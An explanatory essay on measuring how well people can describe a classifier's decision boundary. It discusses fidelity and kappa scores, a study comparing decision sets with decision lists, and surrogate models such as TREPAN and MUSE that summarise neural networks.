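# Measuring whether people can describe a classifier's decision boundary, and how this could help to reconstruct the model

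## What a decision boundary is, and what it means to describe or copy one

A classifier is a model that assigns each input one label from a fixed set. A spam filter sorts messages into spam and not spam, and a bank's model may sort loan applications into approve and refuse. Some classifiers are short lists of rules that a person wrote. Others learn from labelled examples and consist of thousands or millions of numbers that nobody can read as a rule. A model is a black box when people can observe its outputs but cannot tell how it produces them.

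Interpretability is roughly how well people can understand a model, and researchers have never agreed on how to measure it. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined it as the ability to explain or present a model to a human in understandable terms. They also criticised the field for relying on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it" to evaluate it. One way to measure it is to ask people where a classifier's label changes and check their answers. If the answers are good enough, someone who has never seen the model might be able to use them to reproduce its behaviour. Testing whether this works first requires some definitions.

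### Regions and boundaries

A classifier's decision boundary is where its label changes. For example, a classifier might take a loan applicant's income x and savings y, each rescaled to between 0 and 1, and output yes when x > 0.5 and y > 0.4, and no otherwise. Every possible applicant is a point in a square. The points labeled yes fill a rectangle in the upper right, 0.5 wide and 0.6 high, which is the decision region for yes. The L-shaped remainder is the decision region for no. The boundary between them runs down the line x = 0.5 from the top of the square to y = 0.4, then along y = 0.4 to the right-hand edge.

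Formal definitions of the boundary differ. *How to Explain Neural Networks* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2021) places a point on the boundary between two classes if every neighbourhood of it, however small, contains inputs of both classes. (The printed formula sets the two outputs equal, evidently by mistake.) *Decision Potential Surface* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the boundary as the inputs for which at least two classes tie for the highest probability. For a model with smoothly varying probabilities, the two definitions usually give the same points. A bare rule like the one above produces no probabilities, so only the neighbourhood definition fits it. Neither definition fits well for features with no in-between values, such as colour or marital status, where the practical question is which change of a feature flips the label.

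With many features, a decision boundary can no longer be drawn. Logistic regression, a common statistical classifier, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and outputs yes if the total is above zero. Its boundary is the set of inputs where the total is exactly zero, which Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) write as w·x + β = 0 in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. This set is a hyperplane: a straight line when there are two features, a flat plane when there are three, and the flat equivalent in higher dimensions. Their mushroom dataset has 112 features. Nobody can picture a hyperplane in 112 dimensions, but 113 numbers (the weights and the constant) specify it completely.

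A neural network built from standard ReLU units, which pass positive values on and turn negative ones into zero, computes a function made of flat pieces, so its boundary consists of flat pieces joined at angles. Each unit is either on or off for a given input, so 20 hidden units already allow about a million on-off patterns. Language models have far more complicated boundaries. Liang and colleagues estimate that one 8-billion-parameter model has about 10 to the power 169,790 decision regions if every possible output text counts as its own class. Asking a person to describe a boundary only makes sense once the task is narrowed to a few labels.

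A boundary alone does not quite determine the classifier. Swapping yes and no in the square leaves the boundary where it is but makes every label wrong. Dong and colleagues argue that the boundary, together with the regions it marks off, is equivalent to the classifier. This nearly restates the definitions, but it implies that a complete and exact description of both is already a copy of the model. If human descriptions fall short of a copy, it is because they are incomplete, they are vague, or readers cannot apply them.

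### Describing, predicting and copying

Describing a boundary means putting into words which inputs get which label. The usual score is description accuracy, the share of people's written descriptions that judges accept as correct.

Forward simulation is a less demanding test. Doshi-Velez and Kim define it as a test in which a person sees an explanation and an input and must give the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. They also describe counterfactual simulation, in which the person sees the output as well and must name a change to the input that would produce a different one. This comes closer to measuring knowledge of the boundary, because the person must know which way the boundary lies.

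Model reconstruction means building a second model that gives the same outputs as the first, without access to the first model's parameters. The definition refers to outputs because many different sets of weights produce identical outputs, and no amount of querying can tell them apart. For example, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) point out in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* that doubling the weights going into a ReLU unit and halving the weights coming out leaves the network's behaviour unchanged.

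The evidence is against treating these abilities as grades of one thing called understanding. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) gave 1,000 people worksheets that broke models down into simple arithmetic, and analysed the 930 who passed an attention check and reported a full effort. For a small neural network, 556 of the 930 (60%) worked out the right output, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers then changed the input slightly and asked for the new output. The earlier calculations were still visible, but there were no blanks for redoing them. Half of these changes carried the input across the boundary. This time 499 people (54%) were right, which the researchers could not distinguish from guessing. With decision trees, where people follow a branching chart of questions, about 77% succeeded on each task, and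 64% got both right. The drop for the network is modest, and accuracy was already low on the first task, but the result fits the idea that a person can carry out a model's steps for one input without learning much about where the label would change.

A person can also predict a model's decisions accurately without describing correctly how it makes them. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that some participants predicted a simulated AI's decisions accurately but named the wrong pattern when asked what it was using. That fits the study's premise that an ability such as prediction is evidence of understanding, but no single ability captures all of it.

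Copying a decision boundary doesn't require understanding it. Logistic regression usually reports a probability along with its label, and each probability gives one linear equation in the unknown weights. With d features there are d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 suitably varied queries are enough to solve for them all. Tramèr and colleagues did this for every two-class dataset they tried, using 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and their copies matched the originals on every input tested.

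A description can be correct without being precise enough to produce a copy. Suppose somebody sums up the square as "yes in the upper right". A judge could fairly mark that correct, but readers who use it to label points must decide how far the upper right extends, and different readers will decide differently. How much this matters depends on how one scores a copy.

### Fidelity, and the inputs behind it

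The standard score is fidelity. Jagielski and colleagues define it, in the case of labels, as the probability that the copy and the original give the same label to an input from a stated distribution:

fidelity = Pr[copy(x) = model(x)], with x drawn from D.

When the copy is a person who has only a written description and the inputs, its fidelity is the description's reproduction score. A copy that agrees with the model on every possible input is functionally equivalent to it, and has a fidelity of 1 for any D. We should not expect to verify functional equivalence for a large model. Jagielski and colleagues show that deciding whether two neural networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard even with both sets of weights, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in all cases.

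Fidelity measures how often a copy gives the same answer as the original model, including when the original is wrong, rather than how often it gives the true answer. In tests on people, someone who knows the subject can score well on fidelity while ignoring the model. If the model is right 95% of the time, a person who always gives the true label will match it on 95% of inputs. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) describes a forward simulation test that guards against this by balancing the inputs between those the model got right and those it got wrong.

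The choice of distribution D can noticeably change the measured agreement between a copy and the original. Tramèr and colleagues tested each copy on held-out data resembling the training examples and on inputs spread evenly over the whole space of possible feature values. One copy of a neural network, built from 1,112 queries, agreed with the original on 98.17% of the realistic inputs and 94.32% of the evenly spread ones, so it disagreed about three times as often on the latter. With 11,125 queries, both figures were above 99.9%, so the gap reflects an imperfect copy rather than a fixed feature of the method. Which figure is more useful depends on the purpose, since a bank cares about the applicants it actually gets, while someone trying to fool the model cares about unusual inputs.

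*Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the copier had all the training data and settings, but the best copy reached only 93.4% fidelity because training involves chance. This figure is specific to that study's models and data, but it suggests that 100% fidelity is a harsh standard for a description of one or two English sentences.

### A worked example, and agreement by chance

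In the square example, suppose x and y are uniform on [0, 1], so that the probability of any region is its area. The model outputs yes when x is above 0.5 and y is above 0.4, an area of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. A reader who has learned only that "x is above a half" answers yes on the whole right-hand side. The reader and the model disagree where x is above 0.5 and y is at most 0.4, an area of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so they agree 80% of the time.

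That sounds respectable until one considers a copy that always outputs no. It agrees with the model on 70% of inputs and contains no information about x or y. Cohen's kappa, a statistic first devised for comparing two human raters, corrects for this. It is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement one would expect if the two sides gave their labels independently, each keeping its own proportion of yes and no. For the reader, pₑ = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.5, so κ = (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.6. For the constant copy, pₑ = 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so κ = 0. The ten points between 80% and 70% turn out to separate a useful partial description from nothing. When labels are rarer the effect is more extreme: if a fraud detector raises an alarm on 1% of payments, a copy that never does so has a fidelity of 99% and a kappa of 0.

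| Model outputs yes when | Reader answers yes when | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x > 0.5 and y > 0.4 | x > 0.5 | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |
| x > 0.5 and y > 0.4 | never | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| x > 0.5 and y > 0.4 | both above 0.5 | 95% | 60% | 0.88 |
| x > 0.5 and y > 0.4 | both above 0.7 | 79% | 66% | 0.38 |
| x + y > 1 | both above 0.5 | 75% | 50% | 0.50 |

The third and fourth rows show two readings of "yes in the upper right". One reader takes the region to start at 0.5 and does very well. The other takes it to start at 0.7 and agrees with the model on 79% of inputs. That is almost the same agreement as the reader who knew only about x, but the kappa is much lower, because someone who answers no to 91% of inputs will often match a mostly-no model by chance. So a judge can mark the phrase correct without knowing whether it is useful to a reader. A strict judge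 could also reject a useful description, such as "x is above a half", because it omits y.

Kappa still depends on D. If every applicant has x above 0.5, the reader who knows only about x answers yes every time, agreement falls to 60%, and kappa falls from 0.6 to 0. If every applicant has y above 0.4, the same description matches the model on every applicant. Kappa also has no agreed cut-off for "good", and its value shifts with how common each label is, so it is best to report it alongside the raw agreement.

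The last row of the table has a slanted boundary. The model outputs yes when x + y > 1, which is half the square, and someone describes this as "both are above a half". Every point that fits the description is a yes, but the description misses two triangles, each with an area of 1/8, so agreement is 75%. In a thin strip along the diagonal, a reader who follows the description answers no almost everywhere while the model outputs yes on half the strip, so agreement is about 50% and kappa about 0. The description would therefore look worthless on a test that draws its questions from near the boundary, even though it does fairly well over the whole square.

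Adding more rules of the same sort improves agreement slowly. Nine of them ("x above 0.1 and y above 0.9", "x above 0.2 and y above 0.8", and so on) form a staircase-shaped boundary and raise agreement to 95%. Such a collection of independent if-then rules is called a decision set. It cannot match a diagonal exactly, and neither can a decision list, in which each rule applies only when all earlier ones fail. But the single clause "the two add up to more than one" describes the diagonal exactly. How well people can describe a boundary therefore depends partly on their vocabulary, and they can learn to sort by some boundaries that they still cannot put into words.

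### What it takes to validate a measure

Any of these scores could be a poor measure of what it is meant to capture. Asking people to describe a boundary has what measurement theorists call face validity, meaning that it looks like a test of whether they understand the classifier. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) likens face validity to a "sniff test". A measure that lacks it is probably hopeless, but having it is only weak evidence that a measure is valid. Three further checks provide stronger evidence.

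Scores for written descriptions are reliable only if independent raters agree, because each score depends on a rater's judgement of what counts as correct. *Measurement and Fairness* does not include agreement between raters in its account of reliability. Some of that agreement will be due to chance. If two raters each accept 90% of descriptions, they would agree on 82% of them by chance alone, so an observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only about 0.17.

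The score should also correlate with scores on other tests of the same ability, which is known as convergent validity. For example, people who describe a boundary well should be better at picking out the correct rule from a list. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) repeats a warning that the second test may share the weaknesses of the first. If patience or fluent writing raises scores on both tests, the scores will correlate even if neither test has much to do with the classifier. The same paper mentions that measures of social intelligence correlate so highly with measures of mental alertness that it is hard to show they capture anything separate.

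Finally, the score should predict the outcome of interest. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which adapts the same framework to language models that grade text, lists this as predictive validity, meaning that the measurements predict relevant, observable things related to the construct. For descriptions of a classifier, the relevant outcome depends on what the description is for. If the aim is to reproduce the model, the test is to have new readers use the descriptions to label new inputs, then check whether higher-scoring descriptions lead to higher kappas.

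## An experiment in which students described rule-based classifiers

Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, compared two kinds of rule-based classifier by how accurately students could describe them. They showed Stanford students a model that assigns diagnoses to patients, asked them to describe in plain language which patients got a particular diagnosis, and had two raters mark the answers right or wrong. They call a rule-based model interpretable if a person can understand its decision boundaries by looking at the rules. They note that most earlier researchers had called any rule-based model interpretable because people could parse it.

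Students' descriptions were correct 81% of the time when the model was a decision set, but only 17% of the time when it was a decision list. The two kinds of model look similar when written out, except that a decision list joins its rules with "else".

### How "else" changes a rule

The paper's example of a decision list comes from medical records and runs as follows (the BMI and doctor-visit values are evidently rescaled):

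1. If respiratory illness, smoker and age ≥ 50, then lung cancer.
2. Else if at risk of depression, then depression.
3. Else if BMI ≥ 0.2 and age ≥ 60, then diabetes.
4. Else if headaches and dizziness, then depression.
5. Else if doctor visits ≥ 0.3, then diabetes.
6. Else if disposed to tiredness, then depression.
7. Else diabetes.

Rule 3 looks like a plain statement that patients of 60 or over with a BMI of at least 0.2 have diabetes. But a patient reaches it only after failing rules 1 and 2, so its full condition is

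not (respiratory illness and smoker and age ≥ 50) and not (at risk of depression) and BMI ≥ 0.2 and age ≥ 60.

A 65-year-old with a high BMI and a recorded risk of depression therefore gets the label depression. A careful reader can shorten the condition slightly. Everyone aged 60 is also over 50, so the first negation simplifies to "not a smoker with a respiratory illness".

Describing a whole class takes more of this work. Rules 2, 4 and 6 all output depression. Someone describing rule 4 can leave out the condition that rule 2 must fail first, because patients who reach and satisfy rule 2 get the label depression anyway. They still have to account for the lung cancer and diabetes rules, which give some patients a different label. A correct description would be roughly that the list outputs depression for three groups, excluding from each any smokers of 50 or over with a respiratory illness.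 The first group is anyone at risk of depression. The second is people with headaches and dizziness, unless they are 60 or over with a BMI of at least 0.2. The third is people disposed to tiredness, unless they meet that same age and BMI condition or have a doctor-visit score of 0.3 or more.

The paper's example of a decision set is a different classifier for the same medical problem. Two of its seven rules predict depression. One covers patients who are at risk of depression and have had it before, and the other covers uninsured patients with a BMI of at least 0.3 and blood pressure of at least 0.2. Joining the two rules' conditions with "or" describes the class, and the order of the rules doesn't matter.

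That is not quite the whole model, because a patient may satisfy no rule or several. In the experiments, a patient who satisfied none got the most common class in the training data as a default label. For a patient who satisfied several, the model used the rule with the highest F1 score on the training data. (F1 combines how often a rule is right when it applies with how much of its class it catches.)

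### Five proxies for interpretability

Besides testing people, Lakkaraju and colleagues measured interpretability with five quantities that require only the rules and the data. Let R be the collection of rules, N the number of patients in the data, and cover(r) the set of patients who satisfy the conditions of rule r. Then:

- number of rules = |R|
- average rule length = (1/|R|) × Σ length(r), where length(r) is the number of conditions in rule r
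- fraction overlap = 2/(|R|(|R| − 1)) × Σ |cover(rᵢ) ∩ cover(rⱼ)|/N, summed over pairs of different rules
- fraction uncovered = 1 − |union of all cover(r)|/N
- fraction of classes = the number of classes that at least one rule outputs, divided by the number of classes

(The printed overlap formula also pairs each rule with itself, which must be a slip, since the authors give its minimum as zero.) They compared their decision set with the output of three existing algorithms. One learns Bayesian decision lists and also aims for short models. CBA builds decision lists mainly for accuracy, and CN2 is a classic rule learner that makes no explicit attempt to limit overlap. On the medical data the values were:

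| Proxy | New decision set | Bayesian decision list | CBA | CN2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 12 | 11 | 32 | 38 |
| Average rule length | 3.17 | 8.46 | 8.60 | 9.78 |
| Fraction overlap | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Fraction uncovered | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Fraction of classes | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The new decision set does well partly because the researchers optimised it for these targets. Their algorithm picks rules that maximise a weighted sum of seven terms. Five reward few rules, few conditions, little overlap (separately for rules of the same class and of different classes) and at least one rule for every class. The other two reward accuracy. The researchers also accepted only weights that produced an overlap of at most 0.10, an uncovered fraction of at most 0.15 and at most 15 rules. The overlap of 0.09 is close to the limit they chose in advance, so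 it is not independent evidence that people will understand the model.

The researchers define the length of a rule in a decision list as the number of its own conditions plus those of every rule above it, reasoning that a reader must go through them all. If the Bayesian list's 11 rules each had the same number of conditions, an average length of 8.46 would mean only about 1.4 conditions per rule and about 16 in the whole list, against 38 in the decision set. But the reported average for CBA, 8.60, cannot have been computed this way, because a list of 32 rules would average 16.5 even with one condition per rule. That leaves some doubt about how they computed the Bayesian list's figure too. If 8.46 counts only each rule's own conditions, the students with the list had about 93 conditions to read rather than 16.

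The overlap figure of 0.09 is also puzzling. Twelve rules form 66 pairs, so by the formula the average patient satisfies both rules in about six of them. That is hard to reconcile with the researchers' statement that the default label and tie-breaking together decided only 14% to 22% of cases across their datasets. A simpler reading is that 9% of patients satisfied more than one rule. Added to the 13% who satisfied none, this gives 22%, the top of the reported range.

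A decision list always has zero overlap, because only the first matching rule classifies each patient. The "else" that gives the list a perfect score on this proxy also makes its rules harder to describe. The list has slightly fewer rules than the decision set, too. Because the user study included only two models, it can't show which proxies track human understanding. Later experimenters addressed that question by varying the complexity of rules.

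### The test and the results

The participants were 47 students on a data mining course, all familiar with "and", "or" and if-then-else structures. Each student saw either the new decision set or the Bayesian decision list and answered twelve questions about it.

Two of the questions asked for a short paragraph describing the patients with a particular disease, based on the rules. To count as correct, a description had to explain every rule for that disease and preserve how the rules and conditions were connected. The two raters judged each answer independently, and the researchers dropped any answer on which the raters disagreed.

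The other ten questions were true-or-false. Each gave a few facts about an imaginary patient and asked whether they were enough to be certain of a diagnosis. For example, if a patient smokes and has a respiratory illness, is that enough to be certain of lung cancer? Under the example decision set the answer is no, because the rule also requires the patient to be at least 50. Unlike in forward simulation, the input is incomplete, so the student has to consider whether any way of filling in the missing facts would put the patient on the other side of the decision boundary.

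| | Decision set | Decision list |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions correct | 81% (standard error 6) | 17% (6) |
| Seconds per correct description | 113 (8) | 397 (48) |
| Words per correct description | 31 (1) | 121 (17) |
| True-or-false answers correct | 97% (1) | 82% (2) |
| Seconds per true-or-false question | 28 (2) | 36 (4) |

The paper's introduction says people were "three times more accurate" at describing decision sets, but 81% is nearly five times 17%. The gap looks smaller on the true-or-false questions, but guessing alone would score 50% on those, and the students with the list made six times as many errors.

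Students with the decision set mostly failed by explaining only one rule when the class had several, or by leaving out a condition. Students with the decision list also explained one rule out of several, but they commonly ignored the negations that earlier rules impose and described one disease in terms of another as well. For both models, most students wrote a loose collection of alternative conditions, which fits how a decision set works but not how a list does.

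The raters may have been too harsh on answers that mentioned other diseases. In the paper's example of this error, a student wrote, roughly, that patients without a lung cancer diagnosis are likely to have depression. That is wrong as written. But only rule 1 in the example list outputs lung cancer, so "anyone at risk of depression whom the list has not already labelled lung cancer" describes rule 2 exactly. This shorthand is sensible if the reader also knows how the list identifies lung cancer.

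### How solid the description scores are

The raters agreed on 89.36% of the answers. Since 47 students wrote two descriptions each, that is 84 of 94, and the other ten were dropped. Lakkaraju and colleagues don't report how many answers remained for each model, but 42 each would fit, since 34 correct out of 42 is 81%, 7 out of 42 is 17%, and the standard errors match too. In that case the raters accepted 41 descriptions and rejected 43, so chance agreement is about 50% and kappa is about 0.79. Some of that agreement reflects the large difference between the groups, which both raters saw. Within each group, kappa would be nearer 0.7 if the ten disputed answers divided evenly, which is still reasonable reliability for a judgement about free text.

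The disputed answers can't explain the gap. Even if each group lost five of them, and all five were really wrong for the decision set and right for the list, the scores would still be 72% and 26%. The standard errors seem to treat each student's two descriptions as independent, which they probably were not, but the gap is too large for this to matter much.

The times and word counts are less reliable. The researchers computed them only from correct descriptions, so the figures for the decision list probably come from about seven answers, written by students who may have been unusually patient. A correct description of a decision list must also include negations that a decision set doesn't need, so the word count partly measures how long the right answer is.

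The students with the list could have understood much of it and still scored poorly on descriptions, because a description fails if any part of it is wrong. As a rough model, if writing a description takes several independent judgements, each as accurate as the answers to the true-or-false questions, then nine judgements at 82% would all be right 17% of the time, and seven at 97% would all be right 81% of the time. The two tests may therefore have measured much the same difference in ability, with the strict marking of descriptions magnifying it. Students did better with the decision set on both tests, which is some evidence of convergent validity. It would be stronger evidence if the individual students who described classes well also did better on the true-or-false questions, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

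Students may need little understanding to score well on a decision set, because they can find the rules that end in the right disease and copy them out, joined by "or". The common mistakes with decision sets, a missing rule or a missing condition, are what one would expect from careless copying. With a decision list, copying works only for a class whose rules all come before any rule for another class, such as lung cancer in the example above. So how hard a list is to describe depends heavily on which disease the question names.

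### Whether "else" caused the difference

The two models came from different learning algorithms and differed in more than format. Their rules had different conditions, and the Bayesian list had no rule for two of the six diseases, both rare blood cancers, so the students may have described different diseases as well as different models. The students also saw only one model of each kind. Filip and Kliegr (2019), in *PyIDS*, reimplemented the method for learning decision sets and found that repeated runs of its randomised search could return quite different sets of rules. Another run might have given the students an easier or harder decision set.

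A cleaner experiment would present the same classifier in both formats. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Optimal Decision Sets and Lists with SAT*, happen to provide a suitable pair. They take eight items with yes-or-no features and find the smallest list and the smallest decision set that label all of them correctly:

| Decision list | Decision set |
|---|---|
| If A, then yes | If A, then yes |
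| Else if B, then no | If not A and not C, then no |
| Else if C, then yes | If C and not B, then yes |
| Else no | If B and not A, then no |

The two give the same label for every combination of A, B and C, and no two rules in the decision set conflict. Counting each condition and each label once, the list has size 7 and the set has size 11. For both, the correct description of "yes" is "A, or C without B". Someone with the decision set can copy this from two of the rules, but someone with the list has to notice that the rule about B comes before the rule about C. If people still described the set better, only the format could explain it. Until someone runs such a test, the error patterns are the best evidence that "else" was responsible, because only the list makes it easy to ignore negations. I expect the result to hold in the same direction, but its size could be quite different.

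*An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets* (Yuan, Nov and Bertini, 2021) cites the experiment for the general claim that rule sets are more interpretable than rule lists because people can describe their decision boundaries more precisely. The experiment compared only one set and one list, which is narrow evidence for that claim. In the paper's own pilot study, which used rules about diabetes, participants could predict the answers by intuition without looking closely at the rules. The researchers then renamed features such as age and BMI after minerals, so that participants had to read the rules. The Stanford students saw the real feature names, and a rule that links smoking to lung cancer is easy to guess. This could have raised the scores for both models, though it doesn't obviously favour one of them.

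### Cases that a correct description can leave open

The raters compared each description with the printed rules, but those rules don't always determine the output. In the paper's example, one rule in the decision set outputs lung cancer for smokers of 50 or over with a respiratory illness. Another outputs diabetes for smokers of 60 or over with a BMI of at least 0.2. A 65-year-old smoker with a respiratory illness and a BMI of 0.3 satisfies both. The model applies the rule with the higher F1 score, but the printed example doesn't include F1 scores, so even a student who could describe both diseases perfectly couldn't tell which label this patient gets.

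The same problem affects the true-or-false questions, whose answers Lakkaraju and colleagues regard as unambiguous. Suppose a question asked whether meeting all three conditions of the lung cancer rule is enough for a diagnosis of lung cancer. The natural answer is "true". But if the diabetes rule has the higher F1 score, the model labels some patients who meet all three conditions as having diabetes, so the correct answer is "false".

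Yang and van Leeuwen (2024), in *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets*, argue that ranking rules in this way brings order back into a supposedly unordered model. Every rule gains an unstated condition, "unless a higher-ranked overlapping rule applies". They consider this dependence "even harder to trace than in a rule list", where the order is at least visible. Their criticism is fair for patients who satisfy conflicting rules. But if only about 9% of patients satisfied more than one rule, the hidden order affected a small minority. In a rule list, by contrast, every rule after the first depends on the rules above it.

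The share could be larger for new patients. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, point out that the 2016 measure of overlap counts only cases in the dataset, so two rules can have zero overlap and still conflict on a patient not in the records. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, extend the definition to every possible input, so two rules overlap if any permissible combination of feature values satisfies both. They show that people can work out rigorous explanations of a decision set's outputs by hand when rules for different classes never overlap, but find that widely used rule-learning tools produce sets in which such rules do overlap.

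In the medical data, 13% of patients satisfied no rule, and all of them got the default label. Under the raters' guideline, a description of the default class that covers each of its rules would count as correct, even though it would omit all these patients. Adding a sentence that states the default would fix this.

This limits how well a reader could reproduce the model, even with a correct description of every class. If the default label and tie-breaking decide 14% to 22% of cases, the descriptions are certain to determine the label only in the other 78% to 86%. The reader would label some of the rest correctly anyway, by guessing or because the overlapping rules output the same class. The real reproduction score is unknown, because nobody asked new readers to label patients using the students' descriptions. Some of the rejected descriptions of the list might have done fairly well. For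 example, if a student forgot to exclude the lung cancer patients from depression, and only 1% of patients satisfied both rules, a reader would mislabel only that 1%.

Running the missing test on the original models would now be difficult. Filip and Kliegr report that the 2016 datasets are not public and that the released code had no function for applying a learned model to new cases. Their reimplementation selected the same rules as the released code on a standard dataset of Titanic passengers, so a new experiment could use new decision sets learned from public data. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019) later used decision sets to summarize black-box models, and made fidelity to the black box an explicit goal of the learning algorithm.

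## Describing a neural network through a simpler summary

The Stanford students could read every rule of the classifier they described. A neural network has no such rules, so researchers often fit a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the network, and ask people to read that instead. People's descriptions of the network can then be wrong because the surrogate differs from the network or because they misunderstand the surrogate.

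### Extracting a decision tree by querying the network

Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, started from a trained network and its training data. They wanted a description that people could understand and that classified inputs as the network did. Their algorithm, TREPAN, produces this description as a decision tree.

Ordinary tree-learning algorithms find the question that best separates the classes, split the examples by the answer, and repeat this within each branch. The deeper branches contain few examples, so the algorithm chooses their questions on thin evidence. TREPAN gets round this by generating new inputs that satisfy all the conditions leading to a branch and running them through the network to get labels. It considers at least 1,000 examples before choosing each question. (Later methods also train surrogates on counterfactuals,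 which lie close to the boundary.)

TREPAN decides which branch to expand next by calculating

priority = reach × (1 − fidelity),

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the branch and fidelity is the tree's agreement with the network on those inputs. A branch that 20% of inputs reach, with 90% fidelity, scores 0.02. A branch that only 5% reach, with 50% fidelity, scores 0.025, so TREPAN expands it first. The questions can also take the form "are at least two of these three conditions true?", which would take three separate rules to express with "and" alone. The researchers stopped each tree at 15 questions.

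| Task | Network's accuracy | Tree's accuracy | Tree's fidelity to the network | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| Promoters (a type of DNA sequence) | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

Despite these similar fidelities, the trees differed greatly in how well they captured their networks' mistakes. With two classes, a tree and its network must agree when both are wrong, so the table's figures imply that the heart disease tree repeated about 90% of its network's mistakes, while the promoter tree repeated only about 40%. The promoter tree matched its network mostly because both were usually right.

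Craven and Shavlik called comprehensibility "problematic to measure" and instead measured each tree's size by counting its questions and the symbols in them. They didn't test whether anyone could read the trees.

The extracted trees were more accurate than trees that two standard algorithms learned directly from the data, though on promoters the difference was not statistically significant. *NeuroRule* (2026), which evolves sets of rules to imitate a network, reports a similar benefit. It also reports that the network's behaviour can be reconstructed without the original training data. But Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, studied networks that predict numbers rather than labels, and found that surrogates could match a network closely while missing its advantage over simpler models. Some did worse than linear models fitted directly to the data.

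### Two-level rules

A surrogate can usually match a network more closely by becoming more complicated. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) expresses the choice as a minimisation problem, which amounts to finding the surrogate with the lowest value of

disagreement with the black box + λ × complexity.

A larger λ favours a shorter but less faithful surrogate. *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) introduced MUSE, a method that balances fidelity against several measures of complexity at once. MUSE's summaries are two-level decision sets, in which outer conditions define a group of people and inner rules describe how the network labels that group.

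The same researchers had described a nearly identical method, BETA, in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (2017). Their printed example summarises a network that labels people as depressed or healthy:

- For men under 50:
  - past depression, but no insomnia or melancholy: healthy
  - past depression, insomnia, melancholy and tiredness: depression
- For women of 50 or over:
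  - depression in the family, melancholy and tiredness, but no insomnia: depression
  - none of those four: healthy
- Default: three further rules, all of which output depression

MUSE selects its rules from combinations of conditions that are common in the data. It maximises a weighted sum of five terms, which reward:

- few conditions in total
- little overlap between rules
- high coverage, meaning that many people satisfy at least one rule
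- few disagreements with the network
- different features in the outer and inner conditions

The coverage term is essential because MUSE counts disagreements only among people who satisfy a rule, so a summary with no rules would have no disagreements. The researchers also set hard limits of 20 rules, five outer groups, and seven conditions in any outer or inner clause. Finding the best summary is NP-hard, so MUSE uses a local search that guarantees only that the score will be at least about a fifth of the maximum.

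The resulting summaries covered 95% to 98% of people, with an overlap of 1% to 2%. As with the earlier decision sets, this was partly because the researchers tuned the weights to keep coverage at 95% or more and overlap at 5% or less.

Fidelity was less impressive. For a five-layer network trained on the depression data, MUSE reached about 80% with an average of ten conditions per rule, while the other methods needed at least 20 to do as well. The 2017 paper reports about 85% for what appears to be the same comparison. The printed example averages only five conditions per rule, so its fidelity may well be lower. Neither paper reports how often the network outputs each label, which makes 80% hard to interpret. If the network labels 80% of people healthy, a summary that always predicts "healthy" would also reach 80% fidelity.

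### How well people read the summaries

Lakkaraju and colleagues showed each of 33 people one summary of this network, either a MUSE summary, an ordinary decision set or a decision list, and asked five questions about it. In one question, participants read a description of a 65-year-old woman and had to say whether they could be absolutely sure that she was healthy and, if not, what else would have to be true. Under the printed example, she must also have no family history of depression and no insomnia, melancholy or tiredness. Like the students' true-or-false questions, this tests knowledge of the boundary rather than of a single label.

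In a second test, 11 people answered the same questions with customised summaries, whose outer conditions used the features mentioned in the question.

| Summary | Answers correct | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 94.5% | 160.1 |
| Decision set | 89.2% | 231.1 |
| Decision list | 83.7% | 368.5 |
| MUSE, customised to the question | 98.3% | 78.3 |

The decision set again beat the decision list, as in the 2016 student experiment, but the differences in accuracy here are weak evidence. If the three groups were the same size, each gave 55 answers, of which about 52, 49 and 46 were correct. MUSE would then lead the decision set by three answers, or 5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5 points. The differences in time are much larger, though the researchers report no measure of their spread. The 2017 paper gives the same figures for all four conditions, so it describes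 the same experiment, not a replication.

Customisation halved the time, probably because participants could go straight to the relevant group. But the experimenters chose the right summary for each question, whereas someone exploring an unfamiliar network would have to work out which features to ask about.

A more basic limitation is that the researchers marked answers against the summary's rules rather than the network's behavior. A participant could score 100% and still be wrong about the network wherever the summary was wrong. To estimate how well people understood the network, we need to combine their scores with a measure of how closely the summary matches the network.

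### How the two kinds of error combine

Suppose a summary matches a two-class network on a share f of inputs, and a reader applies the summary correctly on a share r. The reader matches the network when both steps go right, or when both go wrong and the errors cancel. If the errors are independent,

agreement = f × r + (1 − f) × (1 − r).

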